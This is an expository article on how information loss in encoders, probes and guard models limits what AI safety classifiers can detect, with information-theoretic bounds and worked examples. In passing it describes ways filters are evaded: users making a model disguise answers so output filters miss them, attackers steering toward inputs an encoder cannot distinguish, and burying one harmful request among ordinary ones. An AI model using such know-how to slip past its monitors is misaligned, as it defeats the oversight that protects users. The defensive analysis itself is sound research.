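# Information loss in learned representations and the limits it sets on safety classifiers

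## What a safety classifier sees, and where information can be lost

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a piece of content is harmful. Companies that run chatbots and other AI products use these classifiers to check the prompts users send, the answers the main model writes, or the actions an AI agent is about to take. Engineers call a classifier a guardrail if it can block what it checks. An output filter is a guardrail that checks the model's answers before they reach the user. Some products check both prompts and outputs. As Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains, stopping a bad prompt early saves the cost of running the main model, but an innocent-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful answer or image, so the output needs checking too.

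Neural networks process words and pictures as lists of numbers. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's activations. A representation is any such list, or any summary of such lists, that stands in for the original input.

Call the input X, the representation Z and the true answer, harmful or not, Y. Y is the safety label. Most safety classifiers then form a chain: an encoder turns X into Z, a downstream classifier turns Z into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The downstream classifier never receives X. If the encoder maps two different inputs to the same Z, both get the same verdict, however large the classifier is and however long its makers train it. Mathematicians call the set of all inputs that share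 one Z a fiber. Trouble starts when a fiber contains both harmful and harmless inputs. (Information theory has a general theorem for this, the data processing inequality: no processing of Z can add information about Y that Z lacks.)

### Two common arrangements

In one arrangement, a separate guard model reads the text. It is usually a language model fine-tuned to answer "safe" or "unsafe"; Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known family. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a guard checks the prompt before it reaches the main model, and a guard checks the answer before it reaches the user. Each check adds delay because it requires a separate pass through a network that often has several billion parameters.

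A guard model takes the text itself as input, but it can still lose information in its own representation Z. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that guard models base their verdict on their last layer and do not use the earlier ones directly. The researchers trained a small classifier on activations from every layer of an ordinary language model and compared it with a guard that other developers had built from the same model. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of harm caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Across seven test sets, the small classifier averaged 86.3 against 77.0 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and 86.7 against 83.4 for a 4-billion-parameter guard from the Qwen family. The small classifier was trained on the training portions of the same seven datasets, which may explain part of the gap.

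The other arrangement runs a small classifier on numbers that a larger model has already computed. These numbers can come from an embedding model, which turns a text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this type. An embedding model with 33 million parameters computes a vector for each token and averages these vectors into one list of 384 numbers. A simple classifier, such as logistic regression, then uses the list to compute a probability of harm, and the filter blocks the prompt if that probability is at least 0.25.

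The numbers can instead come from the main model's own activations, in which case the small classifier is called a probe. Khatri and colleagues trained a six-layer network on the 4,096 activations in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt. It ran in under a millisecond, since the main model computes those activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a probe at Google DeepMind that reads one layer from the middle of the model, scores each token, combines the scores into one, and compares the result with a threshold. Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. OpenAI has served models with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.

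The main model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so they cannot hold more information about the safety label than the full text does. They can, however, present the same information in a form that is easier for a small classifier to use. Khatri and colleagues argue that activations are a richer signal than the text an external guard receives, which is right only in this sense.

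### How to score a filter

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail's false negative rate as the probability that it accepts a harmful item, and its false positive rate as the probability that it rejects a safe one. Lowering the threshold for rejection reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The right threshold depends on the traffic. Kramár and colleagues expected nearly all requests to be harmless, so in choosing their threshold they counted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

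AUROC summarises a classifier's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only ranking, but a filter also needs a threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), four probes reached AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84 on a set of prompts they had not trained on, but at their default threshold they flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

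The error rate, the share of all items that a filter gets wrong, can also be misleading. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a test set drawn from real chatbot users, are toxic, so a filter that allowed everything would have an error rate of only about 7%.

The Bayes error of an input or representation is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach from it, given unlimited data and computing power. It can be above zero even for the full text, since a nurse and a poisoner can type the same question about a dose.

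### Where a filter discards information

A learned projection is any trained or chosen step that maps an input or representation to a smaller or coarser one. A working filter usually applies several in a row.

Some information never reaches the network. Many output filters read the answer without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that users could get the model to disguise its answers so that they made no sense without the prompt. The team replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together and uses about 50% more compute. The policy can also be missing. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that guards with a fixed list of harms, such as Llama Guard 3, never receive the written rule that an operator wants to enforce, so they cannot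 follow it.

Truncation cuts off whatever exceeds the classifier's window, which most guard models fix at 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) found that the effect depends on where the harm appears in the text. The guardrail kNNGuard compares each new prompt with 100 labelled examples, partly through an embedding model that only processes the first 256 tokens. When the task was to spot harmful content, the embedding comparison still reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81 on prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, because the harmful subject ran through the whole text. When the task was to check whether an answer agreed with a source passage, the passage came first, so truncation removed the question and the answer from every long input.

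The embedding model itself can also lose information the task needs. On the answer-checking task, Ronchetti's embedding comparison stayed near chance even on short inputs, where truncation removed nothing, and an embedding model with a much longer window did not help. One reason to expect such limits is that an embedding has a fixed number of dimensions. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that in document search, the dimension caps how many different sets of top results a system can return. The theorem is about search and does not give a numerical limit for harm detection.

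The designer of a classifier that reads activations must choose a layer. In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a probe on a 36-layer model scored best at layer 22, with an F1 of 80.9 against 79.0 at the last layer. The gap between layers can be much larger. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a mid-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, while an early-layer probe scored 0.643. The early probe was better at telling two harmless collections of text apart (0.866), so it was mostly detecting topic. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), however, the last layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.965 on harmful answers, and reading up to eight layers never raised it above 0.969. The choice of layer seems to matter most when the layer is early.

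Pooling combines the values of many tokens into one vector or score, for example by averaging. Averaging gives a short harmful passage in a long document little weight. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe that averages its score over all tokens, and it missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts full of computer code. Another of their probes, which takes the highest score over windows of ten tokens, missed 3% of attacks in the long prompts. Both probes were trained only on short prompts and used activations from the same layer. The activations of individual tokens therefore still contained the signal, and averaging obscured it.

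Some researchers put a sparse autoencoder between the activations and the classifier. This network represents the activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that people can understand each feature. The representation is inexact, and a classifier that uses only the features has no access to the information they leave out. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether such features help to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data, and reported that they did not.

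Models that accept images have one more step of this kind, the connector. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and produces a vector for each, and the connector converts these vectors into a form the language model accepts, often reducing their number. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied one model whose connector turns 576 patch vectors into 64 and another whose connector turns 576 into 144. They compared each image's nearest neighbours (the images with the most similar representations) before and after the connector. Roughly half of the neighbours changed in the first model and nearly 90% in the second. Yet in the second model, the share of image searches whose top result was correct rose from 4% to 11%. A connector can therefore change a representation heavily and still make it more useful for search, and Li and colleagues caution that changed neighbours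 may not mean that information was truly lost.

### Measuring the loss in bits

Information theory gives a way to say exactly what "loss" means. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a safety label Y it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

summed over the two values, harmful and harmless. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another: I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once Z is known. The safety information in a representation is I(Y;Z). The information loss is I(Y;X) − I(Y;Z), the safety information that the input had and the representation lacks.

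Suppose, for example, that a system receives four requests, all equally likely, and only request A is harmful. Two different encoders each compress the four requests into three codes.

| Request | Safety label | Code from encoder 1 | Code from encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | p | p |
| B | harmless | p | q |
| C | harmless | q | r |
| D | harmless | r | r |

A classifier that sees the full request can label it correctly every time, because the request removes all 0.81 bits of the initial uncertainty about the label.

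Encoder 1 gives A and B the same code, p. The classifier receives p half of the time, and the request is then equally likely to be harmful or safe. That leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so the code carries 0.31 bits of safety information and has lost 0.5. If the classifier allows p, it misses A, the harmful request, and if it blocks p, it wrongly blocks B. Either way it is wrong on one request in four, and choosing at random for each p gives the same error rate. Every classifier placed after this encoder therefore has an error of at least 25%, and more training data would not change that.

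That is no better than allowing everything, which is also wrong one time in four. The code still has some value, because a classifier can clear C and D with certainty. Its AUROC can reach 0.83, because A outranks C and D and ties with B, and a tie counts as half. A classifier can therefore have a fairly high AUROC and still make as many errors as a filter that allows everything.

Both encoders keep one and a half of the two bits needed to identify a request. But encoder 2 merges two harmless requests, so it loses no safety information and the Bayes error stays at zero. Whether a filter can work therefore depends on which inputs share a code, not just on how much the encoder compresses.

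In real representations, two prompts seldom land on exactly the same 4,096 numbers. More often, a harmful prompt lands very close to harmless ones, or differs from them in a way that a simple classifier cannot pick up. The information then survives in principle, but the filter still fails. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guard models that never represented the harmful content of a disguised attack from those that represented it and returned "safe" anyway. The usual statistic, the share of attacks that succeed, does not separate these failures, but they need different remedies. More training on verdicts can help a guard that represents the content and misjudges it, but not one whose activations contain no information about the harm.

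## Mathematical bounds on what a classifier can recover

In the four-request example, encoder 1 lost 0.5 bits of safety information, and every classifier placed after it was wrong at least 25% of the time. Both facts are instances of general results that hold for any encoder and any classifier. These results limit how much safety information a representation can hold and relate the lost bits to error rates.

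### The data processing inequality

The data processing inequality concerns a chain, Y → X → Z, which runs from the safety label through the input to the representation. The arrows mean that Z depends on the label only through the input. Every encoder that computes Z from X alone meets this condition, even one that adds random noise. For any such chain,

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove the inequality with the chain rule for mutual information. The chain rule splits the information that X and Z jointly hold about Y into the information in one of them and whatever the other adds. The split works in either order:

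I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X)

I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

The term I(Y;Z|X) is the information that the representation adds for someone who already has the input. It is zero, because the encoder had only the input to work from. The two right-hand sides are equal, so

I(Y;X) − I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X|Z).

Mutual information is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero, which proves the inequality. The equation also gives the exact size of the information loss, which is the safety information that the input would add for someone who has only the representation. Silva, Tobar and colleagues (2024) define information loss the same way in *Studying the Interplay between Information Loss and Operation Loss in Representations*.

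For Encoder 1, seeing the request itself would add one bit for the half of requests that receive code p and nothing for the half that receive q. The average loss is therefore 0.5 bits, which matches the earlier result from subtraction.

The inequality applies at every further step. If a system pools a layer's activations, compresses the result and then scores it, each step can lose safety information, and no later step can recover it. An exactly reversible step, such as a rotation of the activations, loses nothing. A step that adds random noise loses safety information if the noise blurs a distinction that bears on the label. Polyanskiy and Wu give the example of a channel that flips a bit with probability δ, which passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2δ)² of the information the bit held about anything earlier in the chain. An encoder that reports one yes/no feature and gets it wrong at random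 one time in ten therefore passes on at most 64% of the safety information in that feature.

X has to include everything that reaches the encoder. A probe on an answer's activations can access more safety information than the answer's text contains, because those activations also depend on the prompt. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, since the relevant X is the prompt and answer together. By the same reasoning, a monitor that reads a model's written chain of thought cannot recover information that the text leaves out.

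### When a representation loses nothing

The loss I(Y;X|Z) is zero exactly when Y is independent of the input X given the representation Z. Statisticians then call Z a sufficient statistic of X for Y. Polyanskiy and Wu explain that someone who has a sufficient statistic can ignore the original data. In one of their examples, a coin with an unknown bias is tossed repeatedly, and the number of heads is sufficient because the order of the tosses gives no further information about the bias.

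The probability that an input is harmful, P(Y = harmful | X), contains all the information the input carries about a yes/no safety label. An encoder can therefore merge inputs that have the same probability of harm without losing any of that information. A guard that reduces 4,096 activations to a single score could keep all of the safety information, provided that different probabilities of harm always gave different scores. Image classifiers also compress heavily. *Information Theoretic Perspective on Representation Learning* (Pereg and Wand, 2026) cites ResNet-50, which turns 150,528 input values into 2,048.

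Sufficiency always refers to one particular label. If an operator first blocks all descriptions of violence and later allows them in fiction, a score that was sufficient for the old rule may be useless for the new one, because it gave the same value to a threat and to a scene from a novel. Pereg and Wand analyse the extreme form of this problem. Some training methods push all examples of one class towards a single point in the representation, which is known as neural collapse. If the collapse is complete, every decoder must return the same output for the whole class.

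Pereg and Wand study regression, which predicts a continuous quantity, but their argument applies equally to categories of harm. If a representation has collapsed into "harmful" and "harmless", no later classifier can use it to tell threats from instructions for self-harm. They add that representations which cluster by class without collapsing completely may still hold enough variation to separate the members of a class. Only an experiment can therefore show how much a given guard model has lost.

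### Lost information and lost accuracy

Encoding X as Z also cannot lower the Bayes error. Any classifier on Z is also a classifier on X, since one can run the encoder and then the classifier, so the best classifier on X is at least as good as the best classifier on Z. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove this for two classes in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, though most of their paper concerns cases where processing helps a classifier trained on limited data.

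If p(z) is the probability that an item with representation z is harmful, the best guess is the more likely label, and it is wrong with probability min(p(z), 1 − p(z)). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all items.

An encoder can lose safety information without raising the Bayes error. Suppose two kinds of message are equally common, one harmful 60% of the time and the other 90% of the time. The best guess for both is "harmful", which is wrong 40% of the time for the first kind and 10% for the second, or 25% overall. If an encoder maps both kinds to the same code, messages with that code are harmful 75% of the time, so the best guess is still "harmful" and still wrong 25% of the time. But the average uncertainty about the label rises from 0.72 bits to 0.81.

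Silva and colleagues call the rise in Bayes error the operation loss and relate it to the loss in bits. They prove that a representation can reach the lowest error without being fully sufficient, as long as it keeps the information that the best classifier's decision holds about the label. If a series of ever finer representations eliminates any shortfall in that information, the excess error also goes to zero. They conclude that full sufficiency is a conservative target if the only goal is to minimize errors.

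Operators of safety filters usually want something other than the lowest error rate. To spare harmless users, an operator might block only messages with more than an 80% chance of harm. With the original messages, the filter would block the 90% kind and allow the 60% kind. After the merge, both kinds have a 75% chance of harm and the filter allows both. The 0.09 bits lost in the merge made no difference to the error rate, but they matter when the threshold moves. The conservative target therefore seems better for a representation that several filters will share, or when the operator may want to adjust the threshold.

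### From bits to error rates

Two inequalities bracket the Bayes error of a representation once H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing Z, is known. The lower limit is Fano's inequality, which for a yes/no label reads

h(Pe) ≥ H(Y|Z).

Pe is the classifier's error rate, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. The classifier computes its verdict from Z, so the verdict leaves at least as much uncertainty about the label as Z does. Given the verdict, learning the true label is the same as learning whether the verdict is wrong, and the uncertainty about that is at most h(Pe), which gives the inequality. For M categories instead of two, Polyanskiy and Wu's version adds the term Pe log₂(M − 1) to the left-hand side.

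The upper limit comes from Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*:

Pe ≤ H(Y|Z)/2 for the best classifier.

Their proof compares two curves. If the probability of harm given z is p, the best guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), which rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to ½ at p = ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at p = 1. Half the entropy, h(p)/2, equals this error at p = 0, ½ and 1 and is higher in between. The error is therefore at most half the entropy at every z, so the average error is at most half the average entropy.

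| Remaining uncertainty H(Y\|Z), in bits | Lowest possible Bayes error | Highest possible Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The two limits differ because the same amount of uncertainty can be spread over the items in different ways. Encoder 1 leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the label and has a Bayes error of 25%, the highest possible for that amount. All of its uncertainty falls on half of the requests, where both labels are equally likely. A representation that gave every item either an 11% or an 89% chance of harm would also leave 0.5 bits, but its best classifier would be wrong 11% of the time.

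Hellman and Raviv also studied a classifier that may decline to answer. If it gives a verdict only when that verdict has at least a 90% chance of being correct, the share of all items that get a wrong verdict is at most 0.21 × H(Y|Z). With 0.5 bits of remaining uncertainty, that limit is 11%, compared with 25% for a classifier that must always answer. But it leaves some items undecided. With encoder 1, declining to judge the code p removes every error, but half of all requests then need another check. That check has to use the original request, because a second classifier that received only the code could do no better than chance.

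### The limit on hits and false alarms

A filter's error rate depends on how common harm is. The people who run the filter more often care about its hit rate, the share of harmful items it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. The gap between these two rates can be no larger than the total variation distance between the distributions of harmful and harmless items in the representation the filter reads.

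Let P₁ be the distribution of representations among harmful items and P₀ the distribution among harmless ones. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |P₁(z) − P₀(z)|,

with the sum over all representations z. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no representation occurs in both.

A filter that receives Z amounts to a list of representations to block. Its hit rate is the total of P₁ over the list, and its false positive rate is the total of P₀. The difference between them is largest if the list contains exactly those representations that are more common among harmful items than among harmless ones. For that list the difference equals the total variation distance, because the positive gaps and the negative gaps between the two distributions have the same total size, and the factor ½ leaves one of the two. For every filter, therefore,

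hit rate − false positive rate ≤ TV.

Polyanskiy and Wu state the same result in terms of errors. The lowest possible sum of the miss rate and the false positive rate is 1 − TV, regardless of what share of traffic is harmful.

Encoder 1 gives the code p to every harmful request and to a third of harmless ones, so the distance is 2/3. A filter that catches every harmful request must therefore flag at least a third of the harmless ones. An operator who wants to catch 95% of harmful requests while flagging 0.1% of harmless ones needs a representation with a distance of at least 0.949, whatever classifier they use.

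Compressing the input with an encoder cannot increase the distance. Blocking a set of representations amounts to blocking all the inputs that the encoder maps into that set. A filter on X can block any set of inputs, including these, so the best filter on Z cannot outperform the best filter on X. Polyanskiy and Wu prove the result for noisy encoders too, and for a whole family of distance measures called f-divergences.

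A projection reduces the total variation distance only when it merges inputs that are more common in harmful traffic with inputs that are more common in harmless traffic. In the four-request example, A makes up all of the harmful traffic, and B, C and D each make up a third of the harmless traffic. On the full requests, the gap between harmful and harmless shares is +1 for A and −1/3 for each of the others, which gives a distance of 1. Encoder 1 merges A with B, so B's gap cancels a third of A's and the distance falls to 2/3. Encoder 2 merges C and D, whose gaps have the same sign, so nothing cancels and the distance stays at 1.

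The same distance puts a ceiling on AUROC. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies the inequality to privacy attacks on generative models and traces the resulting limit: at each false positive rate, the hit rate can be higher by at most the distance, up to 100%. The area under that limit is

½ + TV − TV²/2,

which *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives as the AUROC of the best possible detector. For many pairs of distributions it is an overestimate. Encoder 1, with a distance of 2/3, would have an AUROC of 0.94 by this formula, but the best AUROC it allows is 0.83. The GAN paper constructs a pair of distributions that does reach the limit, so the formula is correct as a ceiling. Read backwards, it is a warning about high AUROCs, since an AUROC of 0.95 guarantees a distance of only 0.68.

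A filter can increase the total variation distance between two distributions by collecting more samples. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* proves that if the distance is δ for one sample, it is at least 1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2) for n independent samples. With δ = 0.1, about 600 samples are enough for a distance of 0.9. In principle, a system that judges accounts over many messages could therefore distinguish users when single messages aren't enough. But the theorem requires independent samples from the same source, and an attacker who places one harmful request among hundreds of ordinary ones provides only one useful sample. Running more classifiers on the same representation doesn't add samples.

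### Why rare harm is easy to discard

Suppose that one message in 1,000 is harmful. The entropy of the safety label is then

h(0.001) = 0.001 × log₂(1,000) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.0114 bits.

This is the most safety information that any representation could hold, on average, about one message. For comparison, a label that splits the traffic in half carries one bit, about 88 times as much. Learning that a particular message is harmful provides about 10 bits, but the average is low because only 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful.

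Developers train many encoders for a general purpose, such as reconstructing the input or predicting missing words, without any reference to harm. An idealised objective of this kind rewards the encoder for the total information I(X;Z) that the representation holds about the input. Suppose that someone extended the representation by adding the safety label. By the chain rule, the total would grow by

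I(X;Z,Y) − I(X;Z) = I(X;Y|Z),

which is exactly the information loss from before. It cannot exceed the entropy of the label. An encoder that keeps 100 bits about each message would improve its objective by at most about one part in 9,000 if it recovered all of the lost safety information. If space is short, nearly any other feature of the text is worth more.

Under this argument, a general encoder can still keep information about harm. Harmful messages often differ from the rest in topic or vocabulary, and both are useful for other tasks. The mid-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reached an AUROC of 0.933 on a model trained for other purposes. The distinctions most at risk are those that matter for little besides safety, such as the difference between two questions about the same chemical when only one has a dangerous purpose.

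Wang (2026) proves a related result for language models in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*. When a model learns only to predict tokens, the distance between the vectors of two tokens reflects how similar their usual contexts are, up to an error term of √(ε/p), where ε is the model's prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. If the rarer token is a hundred times less frequent, the error term is ten times larger. Good average prediction therefore offers little assurance about rare cases, though a weaker guarantee does not prove that the model represents rare tokens badly. The theorem is also about single tokens, not harmful messages.

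Because harmful messages are rare, the error rate is also an even worse measure here than it was for ToxicChat. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the Hellman-Raviv upper bound on the error is 0.57% for a representation with no safety information, while a filter that allows everything has an error of only 0.1%. The total variation distance does not have this problem.

Developers can change the balance by training on a set in which half of the examples are harmful, so that the label carries one full bit of information. This helps the parts of the system trained on that set, but not an earlier encoder that is left frozen.

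### A worked example with two features

Suppose each input consists of two measurements, A and B, and half of the inputs are harmful. Within each class, A and B are independent and normally distributed, A with a standard deviation of 10 and B with a standard deviation of 1. The averages for the two classes are 10 apart for A and 3 apart for B.

How well a classifier can separate the classes depends on the gap between them in standard deviations, which is 1 for A and 3 for B. For two independent features, the combined gap is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, so A and B together have a gap of √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16. The Bayes error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds half the gap.

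Principal component analysis is a standard way to compress such data. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, without using the labels. To reduce the data to one dimension, it keeps only each item's position along that direction. The variance of each feature over all items is its variance within a class plus a quarter of the squared distance between the class averages, which gives 100 + 25 = 125 for A and 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 for B. The method therefore keeps a direction close to A, tilted 3.5 degrees towards B.

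| What the classifier receives | Total variation distance | Bayes error | Best hit rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.89 | 5.7% | 53% |
| B alone | 0.87 | 6.7% | 46% |
| A alone | 0.38 | 30.9% | 1.8% |
| The leading principal component | 0.39 | 30.5% | 1.9% |

The compressed version retains 98% of the variance, but its Bayes error is more than five times that of the original. The gap is wider at a strict false positive rate, where a filter that could have caught half of the harmful items now catches one in fifty. By Fano's inequality, an error of 5.7% means that A and B together leave at most 0.32 bits of uncertainty about the label. By the Hellman-Raviv bound, an error of 30.9% means that A alone leaves at least 0.61 bits. Dropping B therefore loses at least 0.29 bits of the label's one bit of information.

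Reducing the data to one dimension can preserve all its information about the label. The score 0.1 × A + 3 × B, which weights each feature by its gap divided by its variance, is a sufficient statistic for the label, and a filter that uses it still has an error of 5.7%. But finding these weights requires the labels.

Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved for mixtures of two normal distributions that the principal components with the most variance do not necessarily hold the most information about which class an item belongs to. *Maximum Margin Principal Components* (2017) explains that principal component analysis often works anyway because, in most classification problems, the distance between the classes is large compared with the variation inside them. That distance adds enough variance for the analysis to find the direction that separates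 the classes.

The paper also notes that this help fades as one class becomes rare. The gap between the classes adds variance in proportion to the share of harmful items times the share of harmless ones, which is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.001 when one item in 1,000 is harmful. Suppose the averages of B were 30 apart instead of 3, so that B alone separated the classes almost perfectly. With an even split, B would have a variance of 226, the analysis would give it most of the weight, and the error would be below 0.1%. With one harmful item in 1,000, B would have a variance of only 1.9 against 100 for A, so the analysis would keep A and discard B. A filter with its threshold halfway between the class averages would then misjudge about 31% of the items in each class.

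Unlike principal component analysis, language models are trained to do much more than preserve variance, so these figures are not estimates for a real guard. But the example shows that a summary can be accurate by its own measure and still be nearly useless to a filter.

### What the bounds cannot show

All of these bounds require the true distributions of representations among harmful and harmless items, which nobody has for real traffic. Counting how often each representation appears in a sample doesn't give a useful estimate, because two prompts seldom share exactly the same activations. A direct count would give a total variation distance of 1 between any two samples, even two samples of harmless prompts from the same website.

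Test results give a lower bound on the total variation distance between harmful and harmless data. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful items and flags 5% of harmless ones on fresh data, the distance for that kind of data is at least about 0.85, allowing for sampling error. A better classifier might raise this bound.

The bounds also describe average performance on a fixed mixture of traffic, but attackers change the mixture. If they find harmful inputs that the encoder cannot distinguish from harmless ones, they will send more of those, and the distance will fall even though the encoder has not changed. A filter's performance on last month's attacks therefore does not limit how badly it can do on the next ones.

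Finally, each bound applies to the best possible classifier. Turgeman and Tirer point out that this classifier requires the true distributions, whereas a real one has to learn from a finite set of examples. A real classifier can have an error well above the Bayes error for many reasons, including too little training data or too simple a design. A probe that performs badly therefore doesn't prove that the representation has lost the safety information.

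## Information that is present but hard to use

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, almost surely gives every prompt a different last-token state. "Almost surely" means with probability one, and a map is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output. The last-token state is the list of numbers that the final layer produces at the end of the prompt. Decoder-only transformers process text from left to right, so this is the only position whose activations depend on the whole prompt. The theorem seems to rule out information loss for one common kind of safety classifier, the probe on a language model's activations.

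When a network gives every prompt a different representation, a harmful prompt never shares its representation with a harmless one. Probes on these representations still make mistakes, because a classifier also has to extract the information that distinguishes the prompts, and that can be arbitrarily hard.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The proof takes any two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the network's parameters. A transformer consists of sums, products, exponentials and other smooth operations, so this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one parameter setting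 that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, the network passes on the last token and its position. Otherwise, a single attention head copies the first mismatched token to the last position.

Developers start training from random parameters. The parameters that give two particular prompts the same representation form a set with zero volume, so a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in it. This also holds for all pairs of prompts up to a given length together, because there are finitely many. Gradient descent preserves this result because each step stretches and bends the parameter space without flattening regions that have volume, except on another set with zero volume. The probability that any two of these prompts share a representation is therefore still zero after any finite number of steps.

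Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions, where two prompts produce the same last-token state. They compared every pair among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pairs were 0.001 apart in the first layer, still a thousand times their threshold for a collision, and 0.62 apart in the final layer. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states and compared more than 343 billion further pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

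The theorem does not rule out collisions that an engineer builds on purpose by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding vector. The proof also excludes activation functions with sharp corners and quantization, which rounds a network's numbers to a few bits to save memory. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) adds gradient clipping and low-precision training to these exclusions. Every computer stores numbers to finite precision, so strictly speaking the theorem describes an idealised network, not any network in use.

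Rounding to common precisions seems to do little harm to last-token states. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 8 and to 4 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The prompts that were hardest to separate also moved closer together as the context grew. In other parts of a network, collisions can appear even at 8 bits. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that 8-bit rounding in Llama 3.1 70B made the output vectors of 221 to 287 tokens exactly equal to those of other tokens, though most of these were reserved special tokens. If a system stored its input embeddings the same way, prompts that differed only in those tokens would collide.

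The theorem must fail for long enough prompts. The last-token state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying an arbitrary token takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. Nearly all possible prompts of that length are gibberish, so this does not show that any two real documents have the same state.

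### What the theorem leaves open

If every state comes from exactly one prompt, the prompt adds no information to the state, so the information loss I(Y;X|Z) is zero. The safety information, the Bayes error and the total variation distance are then the same for the state as for the text. The bounds from the previous section therefore give no tighter limit for a probe on an unreduced state than for a classifier that reads the prompt. They also cannot explain why such a probe performs worse than a good reader of the same text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to the model's next-token probabilities, with the same caveat about precision.

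But injectivity is easy to achieve. Suppose we take a weighted sum of the 4,096 activations, using random weights. Two different states give the same sum only if the weights are exactly perpendicular to their difference, which has probability zero. In exact arithmetic, this one number would keep all of the safety information in every prompt. A filter would be unlikely to work on it, because the filter would need to distinguish values that differ only many decimal places down and know which prompt each value stands for.

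Experiments show that recovering a prompt depends heavily on what the reader receives. Nikolaou and colleagues built SIPIT, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the states at all of its tokens. It works through the prompt in order, trying candidates for each token until one reproduces the observed state, so the work grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Giving the search more steps and candidates raised that to 97.5%, so most of the original errors came from the search, not from missing information.

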